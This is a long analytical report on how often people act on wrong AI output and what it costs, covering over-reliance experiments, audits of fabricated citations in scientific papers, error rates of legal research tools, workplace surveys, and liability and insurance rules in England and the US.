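In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. When participants worked without AI, the limit cut their accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not make them follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often. They followed 72.3% of these with the limit and 74.6% without it. Some participants may have run out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer, which could hide an effect of the limit. A countdown also did not make the pathologists in the earlier experiment abandon correct judgements more often.

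A short countdown in a puzzle experiment differs from a deadline at work because people can check a puzzle answer by thinking, while a lawyer has to open a database and read the case. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment that was closer to real work, in which students used ChatGPT for academic summaries and maths. Some said the time limit made them check less. This supports the idea that deadlines reduce checking, but the evidence is the students' own accounts, not a comparison with students who had more time.

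### A belief that someone else will catch the error

Someone who expects a colleague to review the work has less reason to check it. If the colleague has a chance *r* of catching the error, the value of one's own check falls to:

*p* × *d* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

In the accountant's case with a 5% error rate, having a colleague who catches 70% of errors reduces the value of the accountant's own check from $80 to $24. The accountant then saves money by not checking. But if the colleague also assumes that the accountant will catch the errors, nobody checks, and all 50 errors get through instead of 10. Something similar happened with the second lawyers in *Mata* and *Couvrette*.

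Users may also assume that a company has already checked what its chatbot tells them. Blanchard and colleagues looked for evidence on this in a review of 18 studies of AI advice. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Most therefore can't show whether people who accepted a wrong answer suspected it was wrong.

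The review suggests that advertising a chatbot as reliable or vetted encourages users to treat its answers as already checked. This is plausible, but few studies have directly examined advisers backed by an organisation, and the review leaves the question open. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The ruling supports a customer's right to rely on such a chatbot, but it does not show how many customers fail to check answers because they trust the company.

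### When explanations help and when they mislead

An explanation can help users by making an error easier to find, which lowers *c* or raises *d*. It can also mislead them by making the answer seem more likely to be right without giving them a way to test it.

Older studies disagree about whether explanations reduce over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with AI more often whether or not it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that they can help people avoid this mistake when solving maze puzzles. The task may account for part of the difference, because anyone can trace a suggested path through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, while an explanation of a medical diagnosis or a tax rule is much harder to check.

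Later evidence fits this account. Blanchard and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from LLMs increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources, which users can check, reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did visible contradictions in the explanations, which are a sign of error.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of AI explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of five groups and gave each person eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, four with right AI answers and four with wrong ones. Participants had enough background to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned $0.25 each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right.

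| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

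Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning persuade people without helping them judge answers. Their figures only partly support this. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so it seems to have helped people judge a little better.

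People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, but each percentage in that column comes from only about 100 judgements. The 7-point gap between seeing those arguments and seeing no explanation could easily be due to chance.

Participants were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. When they called the AI's full reasoning helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they called the reasoning unhelpful, they judged the answer correctly 67% of the time. People may therefore be too trusting when an explanation is clear and more cautious when it is confusing.

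### Do people trust advice more because it comes from AI?

If people accept wrong answers because they think machines are especially reliable, the same advice should have less influence when it seems to come from a person. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested this at Lancaster University in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half computer-generated, and asked which were real. Each face came with a suggested answer, supposedly from either AI or people. Half of the suggestions were wrong.

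The supposed source of the suggestions made no significant difference. Participants agreed with an average of 48.4 of the 80 suggestions said to come from AI and 46.9 of those said to come from people. Their accuracy was 66% when the suggestions were attributed to AI and 67% when they were attributed to people, about the same as the 67% that people had scored without suggestions in earlier research.

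Participants in the study by Pearson and colleagues agreed with right suggestions much more often than wrong ones, but people judging the faces alone would have done so too. At an unaided accuracy of 67%, they would match about 27 of the 40 right suggestions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. With advice, participants matched an average of 30.3 and 17.3. The advice therefore increased agreement by about four answers for both right and wrong suggestions. Pearson and colleagues find the overall difference reassuring and suggest that participants used the advice strategically, but there is little sign that participants could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

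Among participants who thought their advice came from AI, those who viewed AI more favourably were worse at distinguishing real faces from fake ones. The researchers found no such link among those who thought the advice came from people. Scientific American reports this result without mentioning that the two groups performed equally well overall. The link also appeared on only one of two attitude scales, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ. The study is better evidence that people respond to advice in general than that they are especially influenced by AI.

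### Carelessness or a sensible economy of effort?

Much of this behaviour may not need an explanation specific to AI. People also skim documents from colleagues, and checking everything would waste time. The face experiment supports this view, because advice had about the same effect whichever source participants thought it came from.

Shaw and Nave's puzzle results also support it, although they use them to argue for "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 45.8% for people without it. By the break-even formula used earlier for doctors, participants would have done better alone only if the chatbot had been wrong more than about 64% of the time. Relying on it was a reasonable strategy, partly because many people would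 have given the same wrong answers anyway.

People also take more care when errors have consequences for them, as the economic view predicts. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they were better at telling the two apart. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference.

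Marcoccia and colleagues tested financial incentives without feedback. In one experiment, they paid participants $0.10 for each right answer, took away $0.10 for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. Participants asked for AI advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27 without money at stake, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%.

People also accept wrong answers because they believe the advice, not only to save effort. With those payments, answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% sure. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, participants with AI advice were right 17% of the time but declined only 2% of the questions. Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, so answering made sense given what they believed.

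Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know this, and someone who had found chatbots well informed about films could reasonably expect them to know the colour of a uniform. The experiments show that people can badly misjudge *p*, but not that they have stopped thinking.

People can also keep making an AI system's errors after they stop using it. In an experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from a biased AI system and then continued without it. They kept making the same kind of error, even though copying the AI could no longer save them effort, so they had probably learned its mistake.

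Shaw and Nave's experiments measured how people use a chatbot on seven puzzles. That is far too narrow a test of the strongest version of the opposing theory, which is that AI is as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave hold this view.

A better test would have professionals do their usual work and record whether they check each answer. Researchers could tell one group the AI's true error rate, make checking quicker for another and make errors more consequential for a third. If people check more once they know the error rate, they had misjudged *p*. If they check more when it takes less time, effort was the obstacle. People who still don't check when errors are common and serious and checking takes almost no time are being careless or have surrendered their judgement. Researchers could distinguish these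 two explanations by attributing the same answers to a human colleague. Ordinary carelessness should be just as common with the colleague's work, but surrender to AI should be less common.

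## How often does this happen?

No source measures how often people act on wrong AI advice and lose something as a result. The answer depends on five numbers, and no study has measured all five for the same group of people:

harmful events = uses × error rate × acceptance rate × share not caught in time × share that cause a loss

Each share applies to the cases left after the previous step, so the share not caught is the proportion of accepted errors that nobody finds before they take effect. The table starts with a million uses and applies three sets of illustrative values. Each cell gives the assumed share, then the number of cases that remain.

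| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 0.5%: 5,000 | 5%: 50,000 | 30%: 300,000 |
| User accepts it | 20%: 1,000 | 50%: 25,000 | 80%: 240,000 |
| Nobody catches it in time | 10%: 100 | 40%: 10,000 | 85%: 204,000 |
| It causes a loss | 1%: 1 | 10%: 1,000 | 30%: 61,200 |

None of these values is absurd for some kind of work, yet the result ranges from 1 to 61,200 losses per million uses. The result changes in proportion to each term. If the error rate in the middle column were 0.5% instead of 5%, losses would fall from 1,000 to 100, and if it were 50%, they would rise to 10,000. The acceptance rate can't raise the result as much, because a rate of 50% can at most double.

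The evidence for the five terms is very uneven. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more in February 2026, but this counts people, not uses, and much of the use is unrelated to skilled work. Researchers have measured error rates for particular tools on particular tasks. Acceptance rates come from experiments and vary widely even within one profession. Radiologists followed between 25% and 80% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, depending on the format. Studies of scientific references give some idea of how many errors get past editors. The evidence is weakest for the share of errors that cause a loss, because people seldom record harmless errors.

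Multiplying averages from separate studies can also give the wrong answer, because the next reader is likely to miss the same errors as the user. Suppose that half of the 50,000 errors in the middle column are obvious and half are subtle. Users accept 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones, an average of 50%. Reviewers miss 10% of the obvious errors and 70% of the subtle ones, an average of 40%. The averages predict that 10,000 errors get through, but 16,000 actually do, because 90% of the errors that users accept are subtle.

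### Why published cases give no rate

An incident database cannot give a rate, because it lists harmful events that became public but not the total number of uses. A case is also listed only if someone checks the output, recognises that AI was involved and publishes the result. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes this point about court cases, where outsiders see only the lawyers who were caught and whose judge then wrote about it.

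The number of published cases rises when people use AI more, and also when they check for errors more. Charlotin's worldwide count of court cases, for example, grew about seventeenfold between May 2025 and October 2026. If lawyers and litigants used AI four times as much, and opponents and judges became four times as likely to notice and report an error, the count would grow sixteenfold without anyone becoming more careless. If people stopped checking, fewer cases would be published while the harm increased.

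The count varies by source. In early June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases. The legal database Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions, and Westlaw a similar one to 797.

Comparisons between professions are also unreliable. Law has many more published cases than medicine, but its errors are much more likely to come to light.

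### Invented references in biomedical papers

Studying the references in scientific papers avoids some of these problems. Researchers can check every reference in a large set of papers, whether or not anyone has complained, and they know how many papers they checked.

*Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, audited 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers came out between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. Of their 125.6 million references, the audit covered the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number, which identifies a specific article.

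The program looked up the article that each number belongs to and compared its details with what the paper had cited. If they did not match, automated filters and an LLM ruled out formatting differences such as shortened titles. The program then searched for the cited title in PubMed, two other scholarly databases and Google Scholar. If the title turned up in any of them, the reference was real but had the wrong number; otherwise, the researchers classed it as fabricated.

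They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The figure of 56.9 is the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, not the number of papers affected. About 36 papers per 10,000 (one in 277) were affected, with an average of about 1.6 fabricated references each. The worst cases had far more. In one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 60% of the 30 references checked were made up, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

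Three reviewers examined 500 of the program's results without knowing how it had classified them. By their judgment, its precision was 91%, so about 9 in 100 of the references it called fabricated were probably not fabricated. The test did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

The audit also could not establish why the references were false. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of low-quality or fraudulent papers, and knowingly selling a fake paper is not over-reliance on AI. CIDRAP mentions two authors at the core of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which together contained 15 fabricated references.

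### The estimate of 146,932

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and found a much higher number. They examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three archives of preprints (papers posted before journal review). They searched for each title in two large databases, used an LLM to set aside references to non-academic sources, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

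Some genuine references fail such a search because of a garbled title or an obscure publisher, and this happened before LLMs existed. The share of references without a match was stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated any later excess over that share as hallucinated. They did not judge whether any individual reference was invented. If 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, for example, they would attribute 0.4% of the 2025 references to AI.

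| Archive | Main subjects | Excess in August 2025 (share of all references) |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |

The data ended in August 2025. If the trend continued to December, the four archives would have taken in 146,932 hallucinated references that year. Nearly two-thirds of the monthly total came from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a random 10% of papers.

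Several patterns suggest that AI caused the excess. It was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers with those signs. The invented references were also spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones, as one would expect if authors accepted a mixed list of real and false suggestions without checking each one.

### Why the two estimates differ

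Both studies covered PubMed Central, but their results there differ by a factor of about 27. Papers in Zhao's sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% comes to roughly 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025.

Much of the gap probably comes from the Lancet audit's reliance on PubMed numbers. An invented article has no PubMed number, so the audit included a false reference only if it carried another article's number. False references without a number were among the 23% of references that the audit excluded. Zhao's method may overcount, because it includes anything that made references harder to match after 2022, such as a shift towards citing work that the databases do not cover. The Lancet figure is better read as a minimum, and Zhao's as an estimate of the total that is right only if the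 old baseline still holds.

A third count falls between them. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that seemed not to exist, 22 were fine, and 13 were unclear. If 65 in 4,000 (1.6%) is typical, more than 110,000 of the year's 7 million or so scholarly publications contain an invalid reference. Checking more than 100 by hand would probably have raised the estimate.

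All three rates are shares of papers or references, not of uses of AI. If only a fifth of authors in early 2026 used AI for their references, the Lancet rate of 1 in 277 papers would mean about 1 in 55 among those authors' papers. Nobody knows the actual share. A false reference is also not in itself a loss, and the studies did not track what readers did with the false references.

### False alarms

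Automated searches can greatly exaggerate the problem. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI and reported that 17% were "phantoms" that led to no real work. But 78.5% of the phantoms were real papers whose details the software had scrambled while extracting text from a PDF, and another 16.4% had a broken link. Only 48 citations, or 0.9% of the total, had no recognisable match.

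Checking by hand lowers the counts in other studies too. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were invented.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five citation-checking programs on 104 references, of which 33 had serious problems and 71 were sound. The most sensitive program, RefChecker, found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 of the sound references but missed 15 of the bad ones.

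Such false alarms matter most when invented references are rare. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, 270 of every 100,000 references are invented. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 260 of those and more than 50,000 genuine ones. The test set was small and came from only three documents, so the actual false-alarm rate could be quite different, but even a rate of 1% would produce almost 1,000 false alarms. This is why Topaz and colleagues put each suspicious reference through several filters and Zhao and colleagues subtracted a baseline.

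### How many errors get past the editors?

References also provide some of the only evidence on the fourth term of the chain, the share of errors that nobody catches in time. arXiv moderators reject some papers before they appear, and the rejected papers had 4.5 times the rate of invented references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references in submissions still got past moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

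Figures from Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, suggest that publishers stop most suspicious citations before publication. Naddaf and Quill report that his program flags about ten times as many in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work. One journal editor, Alison Johnston, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

Both findings can be true because Zhao's 85.3% covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, which leaves out the papers that editors rejected. An editor may reject a manuscript full of fake references and still overlook one or two in a manuscript that looks sound. Authors can also send a rejected paper to another journal, so rejection does not always keep its fake references from being published.

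When Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with fabricated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

### Error rates of professional tools

The best-known error rates for a professional tool come from legal research. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free*, tested products that the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had built on their own collections of cases. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 working alone but far more often than the publishers' advertising implied. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) breaks the results down:

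| Product | Accurate answers | Hallucinated answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |

These figures are now out of date. The researchers last updated their paper in May 2024 and noticed the products changing during testing. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel that August, so the study covers neither. False quotations in briefs drafted with CoCounsel, as in *United States v. Farris*, show that the newer products can fail, but not how often they do.

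More recent measurements cover other kinds of work. For example, models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of package names in Churilov's test, and the Madrid diagnostic assistant was wrong in 36% of consultations.

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. An invented package name is a narrow error that a registry search can expose, whereas a diagnosis can be wrong in many ways. Researchers also choose the test questions, often hard ones, while an experienced professional may use AI mainly for easy ones. The error rate used in the chain should be the rate for the mix of questions people ask at work.

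### Surveys of people who do not check

The largest survey on unchecked use at work is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The worker sample had more than 32,000 people in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School. The survey asked how often they had done certain things at work:

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
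| Put less effort into work because they could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Made mistakes in their work due to AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

Among employees who use AI at work, 66% had at least once relied on AI output without evaluating it (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*), and 56% had made at least one mistake due to AI. The usual headline, that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating it, omits that the figure covers only those who use AI at work and includes those who answered "rarely".

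The 66% is a share of people, so we can't calculate from it what share of uses went unchecked. It includes both someone who skipped the check once in 500 uses and someone who never checks anything. Dext's survey of accountants and FixMyCar's polls of drivers have the same limitation.

Failing to evaluate an output is not by itself over-reliance either, because the output may have been correct or too trivial to be worth checking. The question about mistakes also didn't cover whether a colleague caught them or what they cost. The survey was anonymous, but the University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that people may have under-reported behaviour that looks bad. Faulty memory could distort the answers in either direction, and people cannot report mistakes they never discovered.

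The librarian Aaron Tay describes a project called GhostCite, in which 41.5% of 97 researchers said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. Such entries can come from an ordinary library database as easily as from AI, so the figure suggests how little people check references in general.

Records of actual work would be much better evidence than either survey, but outside researchers can rarely see them. A useful log would record the AI's output, whether the user opened the source or ran a test, and whether anyone later found an error.

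### Do better models mean fewer harmful errors?

Better models lower the error rate, which is one factor in how often people follow bad AI advice. *AI-assisted peer review* describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews and checked the 636 citations. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Progress has not been steady on every task. In a later experiment on mental-health topics, GPT-4o invented nearly 20% of its references, and in Churilov's test of package names the best models did no better than the best of 2024.

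The fall from 55% to 18% is about two-thirds, so tripling use would roughly cancel it. In published science, growth in use seems to have outweighed the fall so far. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. Many of the researchers who wrote these papers build or study language models for a living. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of the increase in invented references levelling off, even though models had become better at reasoning and at searching for sources.

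Improved products may even have contributed to the increase in false references. The steepest part of the rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Journal publication times, which Topaz and colleagues put at 100 to 200 days, can explain at most part of this delay, because Zhao and colleagues found the same timing at arXiv, where papers appear without that wait. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which arrived later, made it easy to add references automatically. Such a tool can put more false references into papers than the old chatbot did, even with a lower error rate, because people use it to add many more references.

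Publication delays also mean the newest data describe older models. Most papers published in early 2026 were submitted in the second half of 2025, so the Lancet audit cannot show whether models released since then have reversed the trend.

It is harder to establish whether the remaining errors have become less noticeable, because none of these studies compared how often readers spot errors from older and newer models. The errors are hard to see, however. Maxim Topaz began the Lancet audit after a chatbot that was polishing one of his own articles added a false reference. In an interview carried by the Chinese news site Huxiu, he said that he knew about hallucinations and had checked the citations but missed the false one, which the journal's editor found. The fake references in the audit often named real researchers and fitted the paper's narrow topic.

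A new model can make fewer errors and still cause almost as much harm if the errors it avoids are mostly obvious ones. In the earlier example, 250 of the 25,000 obvious errors and 15,750 of the 25,000 subtle ones got through. A new model that made none of the obvious errors would halve the error rate, but the number getting through would fall only from 16,000 to 15,750. The average error would be harder to catch, with 63% getting through instead of 32%. Harm would increase only if people also used the model more or checked it less, as the accountant did when the tax tool improved.

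People do not always check less as models improve. In the 17 countries that University of Melbourne researchers had surveyed before, average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 in 2022 to 4.3 in 2024, and it declined meaningfully in 10 of them. The university and KPMG think this is because employees had run into hallucinations and adjusted their expectations. People who trust AI less don't necessarily check it more, but the decline is some evidence that familiarity doesn't only make people complacent.

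The kind of error may also be changing. An AI system that searches a database before it answers is less likely to invent a paper, but it can still cite a real one for a claim that the paper does not support. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented references and much harder to spot. Neither their method nor the Lancet audit would detect it, because a search for the title finds a real paper. Someone has to read the paper to see that it does not support the claim.

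## How large are the costs, and who pays them?

Nobody has a reliable total for the cost of acting on wrong AI advice. The known figures also measure different things, so adding a court fine to a dead crop and an afternoon of checking footnotes would give a meaningless sum. The costs fall into six kinds:

- direct losses, such as Wu's sesame crop
- penalties and refunds
- rework, which means correcting or redoing something that AI got wrong
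- time spent checking AI output, including output that turns out to be right
- harm to clients or the public, such as a lost court case or an injury
- loss of reputation

Penalties and refunds mostly move money from one party to another. When Deloitte agreed to return part of its fee to the Australian government, the government gained what Deloitte lost. The cost to the country was the time people spent finding the errors and correcting the report, and nobody has published a figure for that. An order to pay an opponent's legal fees is closer to a real cost because it reflects hours that lawyers worked.

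Loss of reputation is the hardest cost to estimate. The New Zealand law firm Simpson Grierson lists reputational damage among the consequences of Deloitte's Australian report but puts no figure on it. Deloitte may lose some work because of Western Australia's suspension, but a rival firm may gain it.

### Figures for the main cases

Public records seldom show whether anyone has paid a fine or refund, so the table uses "payable" for sums that a court ordered or a firm agreed to pay. The amount for *Moffatt v. Air Canada* comes from *AI Hallucination Rate 2026*, a collection of statistics on the marketing site EliteContentMarketer.

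| Case | Figure | Status | Kind of cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000 | Payable (court order) | Penalty | Two lawyers and their firm |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | $38,877.59 | Payable (court order) | Opponents' legal fees | The lawyer |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | $110,204.38 | Payable (court order) | Penalties and opponents' legal fees | Two lawyers |
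| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | C$812.02 | Payable (tribunal order) | Award to a customer | The airline |
| Deloitte, Australia | A$97,587.11 | Payable (agreed refund) | Refund | Deloitte |
| Deloitte, Western Australia | A$166,000 | Claimed | Refund | Deloitte, if it pays |
| Amazon, March 2 | Nearly 120,000 orders | Estimated | Lost sales | Amazon, sellers and shoppers |
| Moonwell | About $1.8 million | Estimated | Loans it could not recover | Moonwell and its users |
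| Sesame field in Anhui | 150,000 yuan | Estimated | Lost crop | The farmer |

The Amazon and Moonwell losses are probably the largest in the table, but the AI's part in them is also the least certain. Some of the most serious harm, such as the bromide poisoning, has no monetary figure.

### People who never used the AI

When AI is wrong, the losses often fall on people other than the person who used it to save time. Affable lost its case over its lawyer's briefs, and the lawyers who exposed them got $4,209 less in fees than they had asked for. Avianca never asked for its legal fees, so its side absorbed the cost of looking for cases that did not exist.

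Taxpayers pay for the judges' time. Deloitte's Australian report also cost them about A$342,000 after the refund, although the department continued to use it. If an AI tool did cause Amazon's lost orders, shoppers and independent sellers bore part of the loss, even though they never saw the tool's advice.

This split can discourage checking. In the earlier example, an accountant's $30 check was worth $80. Suppose now that only a share *s* of the loss from an undetected error falls on the accountant, and the client bears the rest. The accountant then gets only that share of the check's value:

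*s* × *p* × *d* × *L*

If *s* is a quarter, the result is $20. The accountant saves money by skipping the check, even though it is worth $80 to the accountant and client together. Negligence law can correct this by making the accountant compensate the client, which moves *s* back towards 1.

### Professional negligence in England

A client in England can sue a professional who owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on how such rules apply to AI. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the work, summarises the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

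Professionals must use AI with the skill and care that competent members of their profession ordinarily show. They can be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or fail to test its output properly. The taskforce adds that they could be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the test still applies when doctors use AI. A doctor who missed an AI's error may therefore not be liable if they made a check that responsible colleagues would consider adequate.

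The patient might still have a claim against the hospital. An NHS trust cannot pass on its duty to its patients, so it cannot escape liability by blaming a software supplier. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not careless in allowing its use.

The statement is not binding, and few AI liability cases have reached the English courts. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026) cites two related rulings. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court criticised lawyers for relying on invented cases and warned of serious sanctions. In *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026), a tax tribunal imposed stricter verification requirements after finding errors in AI-written case summaries. Both rulings concern material submitted to a court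 or tribunal. They support the view that professionals must check AI output, but they do not settle how much a client can recover when a professional fails to check it.

### Why the tool's maker seldom pays

A client hires the professional and usually has no contract with the company that made the AI. A negligence claim against that company is difficult because the harm must be foreseeable, and a general-purpose model has many possible uses. The taskforce thinks the developer of such a model will usually not be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A company that builds an application for a narrow purpose is at greater risk of liability because it knows what people will use it for.

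English law also makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not treat pure software as a product. The Law Commission plans to review this. No one can sue the AI system itself, because it is not a legal person. An employer can be liable when an employee misuses one, as for any other mistake at work.

A contract with the AI company often gives the professional little protection. Cybersecurity Law & Strategy's *When AI Gets It Wrong* (2026) reports that many suppliers disclaim accuracy and limit their liability, which leaves the business using the tool with most or all of the risk.

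A company that uses a chatbot to speak to customers on its behalf is in a weaker legal position than a developer of general-purpose AI. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The taskforce expects a similar result in England when a company presents a chatbot as speaking for it.

People who use AI without a professional may receive less compensation if they were partly at fault for the harm they suffered, which the law calls contributory negligence. The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it involves serious and avoidable hazards. A court would probably reduce that driver's damages.

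### The United States

American negligence law leads to much the same result. *When AI Gets It Wrong* predicts that courts will ask whether relying on the AI was reasonable, given how important the decision was, how foreseeable an error was and whether a check was available. These factors resemble the terms of the checking formula. Judge Learned Hand used a similar rule in a 1947 opinion, comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

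Professional bodies have begun to define what counts as a reasonable check of AI output. According to Sneider's *AI and Professional Liability* (2026), the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers to verify that output, and how thoroughly they must do so depends on the task, the tool's known limits and the consequences of an error.

The sanctions in *Mata* and similar cases punish lawyers for misleading a court, but do not compensate their clients. To recover their losses, clients have to bring a separate malpractice suit and generally prove that competent work would have produced a better result. Affable, for example, would probably have to show that its defence against the trademark claim was sound. If it couldn't, it would bear the loss itself, even though a judge has described the lawyer's mistakes in detail.

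### Insurance exclusions

Many professionals have errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which pays when a client sues over negligent work. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O policies and for policies covering company directors and people who manage others' money. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion, which rules out claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Read literally, this could exclude a claim over a legal brief even if the lawyer used AI for only a small part of it.

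Sneider, a consultant, also lists narrower exclusions by two other insurers. Hamilton excludes claims involving generative AI, and Philadelphia Indemnity excludes content that someone created with it while providing a service.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk company that writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in 2026. Sneider describes the scope of the first, and Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the scope of the other two.

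| Form | Type of policy | Harm excluded if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as defamation. Berkley's exclusion matters more than the ISO forms in most cases of bad professional advice, because a client who loses money over a brief or a tax return would normally claim against errors and omissions (E&O) insurance.

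Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, as saying that insurers are "moving very quickly to limit this exposure". She has seen more insurers file with state regulators to use the three ISO forms. The filings show that insurers want the option to add exclusions, but not how many policies now contain one or how many claims insurers have refused because of one.

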